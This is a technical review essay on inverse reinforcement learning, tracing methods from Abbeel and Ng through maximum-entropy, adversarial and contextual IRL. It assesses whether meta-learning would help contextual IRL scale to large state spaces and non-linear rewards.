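# Meta-learning for inverse reinforcement learning in large state spaces with non-linear rewards

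## Inverse reinforcement learning and its two limits: environment size and reward form

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent is trying to achieve, from examples of the agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns the most reward. Classical IRL algorithms worked in small environments whose workings the programmer knew, and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen quantities. Meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data, is one proposed way to overcome both limits. It has to be judged against other methods that had already relaxed these limits without meta-learning.

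### Markov decision processes

IRL describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a commuter driving to work, the state is the road segment the car is on, and the actions are the turns available at the next junction. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, a right turn might lead to the high street nine times in ten and to a diversion the tenth time. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, such as a penalty for every minute on a segment and a further one for a toll. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now.

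A policy π assigns each action a probability in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it. If the dynamics and the reward function are known, standard algorithms can compute the best policy. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value from the values of the states that can follow, until the estimates stop changing.

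### From behaviour to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner has the MDP without its reward function, and either the expert's policy or a set of the expert's trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

Inferring a reward function is more complicated than copying the expert's actions, but the function carries over better to new situations because a planner can use it to work out new actions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as a case where following a recorded trajectory fails, because the traffic is different each time. A reward function can also be written by hand, but Abbeel and Ng, who could both drive, doubted that they could write one for "driving well".

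They assumed that the expert's reward has the linear form R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and w is the list of unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sum of the features it collects:

μ(π) = E( φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … )

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for any w, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert, even if it never finds w.

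Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the expert outscores every listed policy by the widest margin, solves the MDP for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. Once the margin falls below a tolerance ε, some mixture of the listed policies comes within ε of the expert's performance. They proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice, where k is the number of features and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With k = 10, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, and ε = 1 against a maximum value of 10, the bound is about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and practical systems have used far fewer.

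The number of states affects the computation even though it does not appear in the formula. One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments was a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. The features reduced the unknowns in the reward from 16,384 to 64, but the planner still had to cover all 16,384 cells in every iteration. The guarantee also depends on the features. If no weighting of them reproduces the true reward, the learner can perform worse than the expert by an amount that grows with the largest error in approximating that reward.

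### The maximum entropy model and the ambiguity of rewards

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added that many different policies can also share the same feature expectations, and that imperfect demonstrations make matters worse. Their remedy was to choose, among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preferences. It gives a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) the probability

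p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely the more reward it earns. An expert's lapses no longer contradict the model; they are merely improbable.

The learner then fits the reward by maximum likelihood, meaning that it looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of a state s is

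(expert's visits to s) − (current policy's expected visits to s)

Each step raises the reward of states the expert visits more often than the policy does, and lowers the reward of states the policy visits too often. Programs that minimise a loss reverse the sign, subtracting the expert's visit frequencies from the policy's. When the reward is linear, multiplying this difference by the features gives the difference in feature expectations, which reaches zero when the policy and expert match.

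Suppose an expert chooses between A and B and picks A 75% of the time. The model gives A the probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). If both rewards start at zero, this probability is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. A step of size one moves the rewards to 0.25 and −0.25 and raises the probability of A to 0.62. The steps continue until the probability reaches 0.75. At that point exp(r_A − r_B) = 3, so the fitted difference in reward is ln 3, about 1.10.

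The choice data determine only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.10 and 100, because a constant added to both cancels out of the fraction. No amount of additional data on this choice would show which pair is correct.

Longer problems add other kinds of ambiguity. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew on an older theorem about reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting state. A shaped reward causes problems when someone reuses it in an environment with different dynamics, where the terms no longer cancel as they did. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum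 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed to rewards that differ only in states the expert never visited, about which the demonstrations give no information. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length. If an episode can end early, a fixed positive reward per step teaches an agent to keep going, and Gleave and Toyer cited a simulated hopping robot that looked competent when trained on only such a reward.

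The formula p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) is exact only for deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer illustrated how it fails when dynamics are random. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. Multiplying exp(R(τ)) by the transition probabilities gives the successful shortcut half the weight of the safe path, and the failed shortcut almost none. Without discounting, the model thus puts a third of its probability on the successful shortcut, although the expected reward of taking the shortcut is −49.5. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version by Ziebart, fixes this by making each action depend only on what the agent could know when it acted. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) restates the ambiguity of rewards and adopts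 the causal entropy principle to deal with it.

### Four senses of "large"

Computing the policy's expected visits takes the most computation in the fit. Summing over trajectories directly is infeasible, since thirty junctions with three exits each give about 200 trillion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the sum with dynamic programming. A backward pass computes, for each state, the total weight of everything that can follow it, and a forward pass then spreads the starting probability through the resulting policy. The computation grows with the number of states and time steps instead of the number of routes. But both passes run through every state and use every transition probability. The learner also has to solve the MDP again after each gradient step, because the reward has changed.

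An environment can be too large for this procedure in different ways, and progress on one often does nothing for the others.

- It may have many states. This is the mildest case as long as the dynamics are known. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states and learned taxi drivers' preferences over 22 road features, though they sped up the fit by considering only reasonably good routes. For 53 percent of held-out trips, the predicted route shared at least 90 percent of its distance with the real one, against 43 percent for a model that picked the fastest route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) went to hundreds of millions of states by compressing the road graph and spreading the work across machines, and reported routes 16 to 24 percent better in quality. Neither system used meta-learning.
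- It may have continuous states. The joint angles of a robot arm take infinitely many values, so there is no list of states for the two passes to run through. Ng and Russell already treated linear rewards over potentially infinite state spaces in 2000, so an infinite state space was not in itself new territory for IRL.
- Its dynamics may be unknown. Nobody has a table of probabilities for how almonds slide out of a tilted cup. The learner has to try actions and watch what happens, however few states there are.
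- It may contain many tasks, or infinitely many. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, let the reward depend on a context, such as a patient's age and weight. Their state space is finite and their methods take the dynamics as known, but the contexts come from a continuous range, and each one defines an MDP of its own.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) describes the partition function as intractable when state and action spaces are large or continuous and when the dynamics are unknown. The road networks show that maximum entropy IRL can still work in a large state space, given a known map and enough engineering.

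### Two senses of "non-linear"

The limit on the form of the reward is also ambiguous, because a reward can be non-linear in the context or in the state features. Belogolovsky and colleagues write the reward in context c as f(c) · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of state features and the reward mapping f gives the weights for each context. They take f to be linear in their theory but use a neural network for it in some experiments. The neural network makes the model non-linear in the context, but within any one context the reward is still a weighted sum of the state features.

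If the weight on low blood pressure rises steeply for patients over seventy, the reward mapping is non-linear, but the reward for each patient is still linear. A reward can also be non-linear in the state itself. For example, a state may be good only when it is close to two particular objects at once. No weighted sum of the two distances can express this, even for one task in one context. A network that maps contexts to weights does not help unless someone has already supplied a feature for the combination.

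### How single-task methods loosened both limits

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) extended maximum entropy IRL to non-linear rewards by replacing w · φ(s) with a neural network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. The gradient barely changes. The program still computes the difference in state visits between the expert and the policy, then backpropagates it through the network to adjust the weights.

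The tests used grids, one of them with 32 by 32 cells. In the Binaryworld test, every cell is red or blue, and a cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot represent this reward, because it cannot rise at four blue cells and then drop at five. The network reconstructed the pattern with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations, while the linear method and a method based on Gaussian processes did clearly worse. On an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process method to reach the same quality.

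The advance was only in the form of the reward, because each update still required solving a small MDP with known dynamics. Gleave and Toyer also noted that the theoretical argument from matching feature expectations no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, leaving a maximum likelihood fit that appears to work well in practice.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, also handled continuous states and unknown dynamics. They learned a cost c, the negative of a reward, and estimated the partition function from sampled trajectories instead of computing an exact sum. They weighted each trajectory τ by exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces it, so that trajectories the policy produces often do not count too heavily. Such estimates are poor when the sampling policy rarely visits low-cost regions, so Finn and colleagues repeatedly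 improved the policy on the current cost and updated the cost using the resulting samples.

Using 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, the method taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. The robot placed the plate in every trial and poured successfully in 85 percent. With an earlier sampling method, it never placed the plate and poured successfully in 10 percent of trials. The new method also failed every pouring trial when it used a simpler cost, a weighted sum of fixed quadratic terms in the robot's state, which is direct evidence that the linear form was an obstacle on this task. A hand-designed cost for the dish rack made the robot move so abruptly that it cracked a plate.

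The learned cost itself generalized less well. When the researchers froze it and trained a new policy on it for new cup positions, pouring succeeded in 34 percent of trials. They got the higher figure by continuing to learn the cost alongside the policy in the new positions. They also tried to learn costs directly from image pixels, but this failed because the demonstrations constrained the cost too little.

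Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, replaces the estimate over whole trajectories with a judgement on single steps. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from those of the learner's policy. The discriminator's output is the probability that a step came from the expert, and it has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) )

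The function f is the learned reward, usually a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Because the program fills in π, the classifier can improve only by changing f. Training alternates between three operations:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains on these and on the expert's trajectories, which updates f.
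3. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The term −log π(a|s) rewards the policy for spreading out its choices, as the maximum entropy model requires. When the policy and the expert are indistinguishable, D equals one half everywhere, so exp(f) must equal the expert's action probability. In the choice between A and B, f would settle at ln 0.75 for A and ln 0.25 for B, which again differ by ln 3. The loop never sums over all trajectories or uses a table of transition probabilities, but the learner does need to run its policy many times in a real or simulated environment.

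A reward learned in this form still depends on the training dynamics, since it scores each action by how the expert acts in that environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g depends only on the state and h absorbs the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and meet a mild connectivity condition, and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

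They tested the split by changing the environment after learning. In a maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently; the other methods kept taking the old, blocked path. In a harder test, they trained on a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl with the hind legs and scored 130. A policy copied from the expert by GAIL, an imitation method that recovers no reward, scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward produced the right kind of movement but less than half of the attainable score.

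The state-only reward performs worse when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, it scored 892, against 1,840 for a reward that could also depend on actions. A user therefore has to decide in advance whether the reward must still work if the dynamics change.

### The cost that remained

By 2017, IRL could fit neural-network rewards in continuous environments with unknown dynamics, but only for one task at a time. Fu and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 expert demonstrations per benchmark task, all produced by a policy already trained on the true reward. Human demonstrations are harder to collect, and a robot that has used 30 of them to learn to pour must start from scratch when it learns to open a door. This was Yu and colleagues' main complaint about existing methods, since collecting demonstrations for all kinds of doors, or all possible target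 positions, can be impractical.

Flexible rewards make the shortage of demonstrations worse, because a network with thousands of parameters can fit a few trajectories in many wrong ways. When tasks vary continuously, as they do with a patient's age and weight, there are too many to collect enough demonstrations for each. The learner has to reuse what it learned on earlier tasks, either through a network that takes a description of the task as input or through a shared starting point for training, which model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) provides.

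## Contextual inverse reinforcement learning and the proposal to add meta-learning

Belogolovsky and colleagues took the first of these two routes. Their reward model takes a description of the task as input, so a single model covers every patient or every driver, including those for whom no demonstrations exist. They posted the work in 2019, revised it in December 2020 and published it in the journal *Machine Learning* in May 2021. In the closing sentence, they suggest combining the method with meta-learning in later research. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the method could already do and on which step keeps it from working in larger environments.

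### The contextual MDP and the reward mapping

A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions. Each context c defines one MDP, with its own reward function R_c and possibly its own dynamics. The learner can observe the context, which stays the same throughout an episode. For example, in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, a patient's age is part of the context, while blood pressure is part of the state because it changes from hour to hour.

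The theory assumes that the reward is linear in both the context and the state features:

R_c(s) = cᵀW φ(s)

Here c is a list of d non-negative numbers that add up to 1, φ(s) is a list of k state features, and W is a table with d rows and k columns that the learner must find. Each row of W holds the reward weights for one pure type of task, and the weights for a given context are an average of the rows, weighted by c. Suppose the first row describes an ambulance, with weights of 1 on speed and 0 on staying on the road, and the second row describes a bus, with weights of 0.2 and 1. A vehicle with c = (0.25, 0.75) then has weights of 0.4 on speed and 0.75 on staying on the road.

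Belogolovsky and colleagues rejected the simpler design of adding the context to the state and running ordinary IRL, because the enlarged MDP needs a copy of every state for every context. Copying the states multiplies the planning time and is impossible when contexts vary continuously. They also decided against learning a contextual policy, which maps the state and the context to an action. Such policies are hard to analyse, and a small change in the context can switch the best action even though the reward changes smoothly.

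### A convex loss with corners

For each training context, the learner has a demonstration by an expert. Given a candidate table W, it computes the policy π̂_c that is optimal for the reward W assigns to context c, and compares it with the expert's policy π*_c:

Loss(W) = E_c [ cᵀW · ( μ(π̂_c) − μ(π*_c) ) ]

As before, μ stands for feature expectations, and E_c is the average over contexts. The loss in each context is the amount by which the learner's policy outperforms the expert's under the candidate reward. It cannot be negative, because π̂_c is the best policy for that reward. The average loss is zero when the expert's behaviour is optimal in every context.

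A table of zeros also brings the loss to zero, so the ambiguity of rewards remains. One remedy, used in one of the paper's algorithms, is to require the entries of W to be non-negative and sum to 1.

The loss is convex in W, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. For any fixed policy, the expression inside the average is linear in W. Since π̂_c is the policy that maximises this expression, its value at each W is the maximum of many linear functions, which is convex. Averaging over contexts preserves convexity.

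But the loss surface has corners, where the loss has no derivative. Suppose there are two roads, with feature expectations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert takes the first. If the candidate reward gives the first road the higher weight, the learner also takes it and the loss is zero. If it gives the second road the higher weight, the learner takes that one and the loss is the second weight minus the first. Plotted against this difference, the loss is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, with a corner where the weights are equal and the optimal policy switches.

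A subgradient takes the derivative's place. At a smooth point it equals the derivative, and at a corner it is the slope of any line that touches the graph without crossing above it. Belogolovsky and colleagues proved that one subgradient for a single context is

c ⊙ ( μ(π̂_c) − μ(π*_c) )

where ⊙ multiplies every entry of c by every entry of the difference, which gives a table of the same shape as W. This is close to the update in maximum entropy IRL, where the gradient is also a difference between the policy's features and the expert's. The additions are the factor c, and a policy that always takes the best action instead of spreading its choices.

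Suppose that c = (0.25, 0.75) and that the learner's feature expectations exceed the expert's by 2 on the first feature and fall short by 1 on the second. The difference is (2, −1), and the subgradient has the rows (0.5, −0.25) and (1.5, −0.75). With a step size of 0.1, the first row of W changes by (−0.05, +0.025) and the second by (−0.15, +0.075). Summing these changes, weighted by the entries of c, shows that the update lowers this context's reward weight on the first feature by 0.125 and raises its weight on the second by 0.0625, before the algorithm projects W back into its permitted range.

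The same step also changes the reward in contexts without a demonstration. For c = (0.75, 0.25), the weights move by (−0.075, +0.0375), which is 60 percent as far as in the demonstrated context. In the linear model, the overlap between two contexts determines how much a demonstration in one affects the other, so the weights would not move at all in a context that has no overlap with the demonstrated one.

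### Mirror descent, evolution strategies and the ellipsoid method

The paper compares three families of algorithms for finding W. One is mirror descent, which takes steps like the one above while keeping W in a permitted set. One form of it, projected subgradient descent, subtracts the step and then moves W to the nearest permitted point. The other, exponentiated weights, multiplies each entry of W by a factor that depends on the subgradient, and keeps the entries non-negative with a sum of 1.

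Evolution strategies add random noise to W many times, compute the loss for each noisy copy, and move W away from the noise that raised the loss, without using the subgradient. In the driving experiments, each step used 250 or 500 noisy copies, and computing the loss for each one meant solving the MDP again.

The ellipsoid method maintains a region that is guaranteed to contain the true W and uses its centre as the current guess. An expert judges the resulting policy in each new context. If the policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε, the expert gives a demonstration, which rules out half of the region. The algorithm then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid, whose centre becomes the next guess.

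Belogolovsky and colleagues summarised how the number of demonstrations grows with the size of W and with the permitted error ε. "Exact" means the learner receives the expert's true feature expectations, and "sampled" means it estimates them from trajectories.

| Method | Growth with size, exact | Growth with size, sampled | Growth with error, exact | Growth with error, sampled | Extends to neural networks |
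|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected subgradient descent | dk | dk | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | yes |
| Exponentiated weights | log(dk) | log(dk) | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | no |
| Evolution strategies | dk | d²k² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | yes |
| Ellipsoid method | d²k² | d²k⁴ | log(1/ε) | 1/ε² | no |

For the ellipsoid method with exact feature expectations, the full bound on the number of rounds in which the policy is more than ε from optimal is

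2dk(dk + 1) · ln( 4k√(dk) / ((1−γ)ε) )

With three context entries, three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this comes to about 1,060 rounds. With the hospital study's 7 context variables and 5,005 features, and γ = 0.7, it is about 40 billion. These are worst-case figures, but they show that a method can need very few extra demonstrations for a more accurate answer and still be useless when W is large. Exponentiated weights scales best with the size of W, since the logarithm of 7 × 5,005 = 35,035 is only about 10.5. However, it doesn't allow negative weights, so a penalty has to be expressed as the absence of a good feature.

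The guarantees also concern different quantities. The bound for the ellipsoid method limits the number of failures under the true reward. The other methods reduce a loss that compares policies under the learned reward, so the loss could in principle be low even if the learned reward is wrong. In the driving simulator, however, the value under the true reward rose as the loss fell.

The ellipsoid method is safer because the expert steps in whenever the policy is not good enough. But it needs the expert throughout training, whereas descent methods can learn from existing records. That requirement is hard to meet in hospitals, which have plenty of records but few clinicians with time to grade every proposal an algorithm makes.

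For a nonlinear mapping, the program replaces cᵀW with a neural network f_W(c), which outputs the reward weights for the context. It computes the same difference in feature expectations and backpropagates it through the network. Belogolovsky and colleagues noted that the analysis of mirror descent extends to other mappings that are convex in their parameters and have a computable derivative. Multilayer neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not cover the version that later did best on real data.

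### Acting in a context without demonstrations

Once the mapping is learned, it immediately gives a reward function for a new context. The agent still needs a policy for that context, and finding one normally means solving another MDP. Generalized policy improvement (Barreto et al., 2017) avoids most of this work by reusing policies from the training contexts.

The technique assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the dynamics are the same in all contexts, the features that an old policy will collect do not depend on the new context. The program can therefore store these features for each state and action, then multiply them by the new reward weights to calculate how well the old policy would do. In each state, the agent takes the action that scores highest under any of the stored policies. The agent can do better than every stored policy because it can follow different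 policies in different states.

The loss in value compared with the optimal policy for context c is at most

2 φ_max / (1−γ) · min_j ‖c − c_j‖

where the last factor is the distance to the nearest training context, measured by the largest difference in any one entry, and φ_max bounds the size of the rewards. With φ_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10. If every entry of the new context lies within 0.05 of a training context, the loss is at most 1. Keeping every possible context that close to a stored one becomes expensive as the number of context variables grows.

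If the dynamics also depend on the context, the stored feature expectations are no longer valid. The agent can still borrow the policy of the nearest training context, with the weaker bound

2 (φ_max + γ d V_max) / (γ(1−γ)) · ‖c − c_j‖

where V_max is the largest possible value. In the same example with three context entries and V_max = 10, this gives about 31. Values lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20 and the bound says nothing. It becomes informative only for contexts much closer together. Belogolovsky and colleagues also suggested using a borrowed policy as the starting point for planning, which then finishes sooner.

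### From a 12-cell grid to hospital records

The first experiment tested whether a contextual method saves computation. On a grid of 3 by 4 cells, each context was a set of preferences over the 12 cells. Projected subgradient descent worked with the 12 states directly, while a variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ran on an enlarged MDP with a copy of the grid for every context, so 100 contexts would produce 1,200 states. The variant's time per iteration grew with the number of contexts, while the contextual method's did not increase. The contextual method also ended with slightly higher value, although the variant matched the expert's actions slightly more often.

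The driving simulator had a three-lane highway, a slower car to avoid and 1,531 states. The context set the relative priority of speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so the best behaviour differed between an ambulance and a bus, for example. On 80 unseen contexts, all the methods eventually reached the expert's value. The descent methods needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method, although the table suggests the opposite for small errors. But the descent methods reused old demonstrations, which the theory does not account for.

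An early version of the paper added a driving experiment with a non-linear mapping from context to reward weights. The true reward used one set of weights if any entry of the context reached 0.55, and another otherwise. A neural network handled this mapping. The ellipsoid method, which assumes a linear mapping, failed to generalize and kept requiring demonstrations.

For sepsis, Belogolovsky and colleagues first built a simulator from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They grouped patients' measurements into a finite set of states and estimated the transitions from the data. The simulated expert was optimal for a known reward mapping, so they could check a learned policy's value as well as its resemblance to the expert. Learning from trajectories of 40 steps reduced relative value by less than half a percent compared with learning from exact feature expectations.

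They also compared contextual IRL with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state and context. Cloning reproduced the training data almost perfectly but did badly on new patients until it had many demonstrations. Contextual IRL did about equally well on old and new patients, even with little data. The same happened with a non-linear mapping that switched between two sets of weights at an age threshold. Contextual IRL could plan with the simulator's true dynamics. The researchers tried to offset this advantage by giving the cloning network a compressed description of the dynamics.

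These non-linear tests were fairly easy because both rules switch between two fixed sets of weights, and the age rule depends on a single variable. They show that the network can represent an abrupt switch that a linear mapping cannot, but not that it can learn complicated relations between patients and treatment goals in general.

#### The test on real clinicians

The last experiment used 14,591 patient trajectories instead of a simulated expert. Each trajectory was longer than 40 hours and was divided into 4-hour steps. Seven variables made up the context: gender, age, weight, a coma score, a score for other illnesses, whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start, and whether this was a readmission. The actions were five dose ranges of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

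The researchers clustered five changing measurements, including blood pressure and fluid balance, into 5,000 states. They chose among possible clusterings partly by how consistently clinicians acted within a state, a criterion that helps any method that predicts actions from states. They also divided the patients into five groups and estimated separate dynamics for each group. They used 60% of the trajectories for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

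On the test patients, contextual IRL with a neural mapping chose the same dose range as the clinician 83.74 percent of the time, compared with 45.17 percent for a linear mapping and 73.12 percent for behavioural cloning. Belogolovsky and colleagues also cited two earlier methods that scored 80 and 79 percent on a similar dataset. They took the results as evidence that physicians adapt treatment to the patient's context.

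The comparison between the two mappings is more informative, since both used the same states, dynamics and features. The gap of nearly 39 points suggests that a linear mapping was badly inadequate here. The comparison with cloning is harder to interpret because the networks differed in size as well as method. The reward network's layer sizes imply roughly 350 million weights, against about 3 million for the cloning network. The results also don't include a rule that always predicts the most common dose, so it is unclear how much of the 83.74 percent is easy to reach.

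Accuracy in this test means agreement with what clinicians did. It does not show that the recommended doses would have helped patients as much as the clinicians' doses, let alone more. In the simulator, policies with fairly low accuracy had nearly perfect value, because different actions can be equally good. With real patients, the true reward is unknown, so nobody could measure value.

In this test, a linear reward model could still assign any reward to any state, because each of the 5,000 states had its own feature. Each of the five actions also had one, which added a bonus or penalty for each dose. The reward could therefore be non-linear in the patient's measurements, but only if the model learned a separate number for every state. What it learned about one cluster of patients' measurements carried over to a neighbouring cluster only through the network's shared layers. This approach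 would not work with continuous states, because it would need infinitely many features.

### Which limits remained

By the end of 2020, the method could handle infinitely many tasks, including ones not used in training, and its neural mapping had worked well in simulation and on clinical records.

The remaining limits mainly concerned the environment, which still had to be finite, with dynamics that were either known or, as for sepsis, estimated beforehand. Belogolovsky and colleagues treated this estimation as a separate problem, as is common in the field, and pointed out that if the estimate changes during training, so does the IRL problem.

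Most importantly, every training step required an optimal policy for each sampled context. In the sepsis study, each step used 32 patients and so required solving 32 MDPs with 5,000 states each. A full table of transition probabilities for 5,000 states and five actions has 125 million entries, and it would be a hundred times larger with ten times as many states. Generalized policy improvement reduces planning only after training, for new contexts.

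### The proposal and its mismatch

The paper ends by suggesting that future work could combine contextual IRL with meta-learning "in order to cope with infinitely large MDPs and non-linear mappings". It cites the 2017 paper that introduced MAML, which learns starting parameters that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps. Belogolovsky and colleagues gave no algorithm, proof or experiment for the combination, and the sentence is the same in the journal version.

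For non-linear mappings, adding meta-learning is plausible but not obviously needed, because the neural mapping already worked in the tests. A better starting point might reduce the number of demonstrations the network needs, but it would not restore the guarantee, since the loss would still not be convex in the network's weights.

For infinitely large MDPs, the suggestion is incomplete because the loss depends on a planner, and a different starting point for the reward network does not remove that obstacle. A direct combination would need one optimal policy per training task to compute the adaptation step and another to compute the loss after adaptation, so a single adaptation step would double the planning work. To handle continuous states, researchers would also have to replace the exact planner, for instance with the sampling methods of Finn and colleagues or with adversarial IRL. Meta-learning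 could then reduce the data needed for each task, but sampling would be what allows the system to work in a continuous environment.

A more basic difficulty is that the two methods need different information about a new task. Contextual IRL is zero-shot, so it produces a reward function from the patient's age, weight and other variables without a demonstration for that patient. MAML is few-shot and needs examples from the new task before it can adapt. When a patient has just arrived in intensive care, the variables for contextual IRL are on the chart. The examples for MAML would be several hours of a good clinician's decisions for that patient, and the most urgent choices would be past by the time they were collected.

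Belogolovsky and colleagues were aware of the difference. Other researchers had applied MAML to IRL in 2018, two years before the revision that contains the proposal. Belogolovsky and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because those methods address few-shot adaptation. They therefore recommend methods that they treat, in the same paper, as solving a different problem.

Contextual inverse reinforcement learning and meta-learning could still complement each other when the observed context omits relevant information. Two patients with identical values on all seven variables may need different treatment, and two hospitals may follow different practices. A network could produce an initial reward function from the context, then adjust it with a few gradient steps on recent decisions. An evaluation would need to measure performance before and after the adjustment to separate the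 contribution of the context from that of the recent decisions.

### Contextual rewards after 2020

No published work through 2026 appears to have combined this method with MAML. The closest work is *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (2021), which combines gradient-based meta-learning with adversarial IRL. It draws on the meta-IRL systems of 2018 and 2019 and, like them, is a few-shot method.

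Most later work on meta-IRL has used context-based methods, which condition the reward on a hidden variable, rather than gradient-based methods, which learn a starting point. *Generalize and Guide* (2026), a paper on few-shot IRL, divides the field into these two groups and cites three examples of the first but only one of the second, a system published in 2019. This list is short and omits the 2021 system, but the balance is consistent with the rest of the literature.

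"Context" means something different in these methods. In the work of Belogolovsky and colleagues, the context is a set of facts that the user supplies. In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is a latent variable that the system has to infer. The reward, the dynamics and the starting state can all depend on it. One reason the paper gives for using this approach instead of gradient-based meta-learning is that it can use data that the current policy did not produce, which suits learning from demonstrations. With a latent context, nobody has to list the relevant facts about a task in advance, but the system needs demonstrations to infer the context, so it loses the zero-shot property.

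*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) uses latent contexts for problems with very many agents. A mean field game replaces individual agents with a description of how the whole population is distributed, so the model does not grow with each additional agent. According to the paper, the method can handle "super large-scale tasks", where scale means the number of interacting agents rather than the number of states each agent can be in.

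Others have continued to study rewards that vary with context. Tanskanen, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Policies Enable Efficient and Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Populations*, used policies that take a context as input to learn about populations, with adversarial IRL as a baseline. Belogolovsky and colleagues had avoided such policies for lack of theory. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) also studies context-dependent rewards and cites several meta-IRL systems as related work.

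The zero-shot problem with a visible context has received more attention in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent is given the reward. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes contextual MDPs as the framework for most research on this kind of generalization, in which the agent trains in some contexts and then faces one it has not seen. In that research, the context often describes physical properties of the environment rather than anyone's preferences.

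Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, came closest to what contextual IRL would need in continuous environments. Their theory allows continuous states and actions, and training takes place in a single context c₀. They approximate the reward in a nearby context c by a straight-line extrapolation:

R_c ≈ R_c₀ + (rate of change of R with the context) · (c − c₀)

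They extrapolate the dynamics in the same way. The agent can then turn each recorded step into an artificial step from a nearby context and train on both. For smooth rewards and dynamics, they proved a bound on the error in the estimated value of an action. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the contexts, whereas the bound for generalized policy improvement grows linearly.

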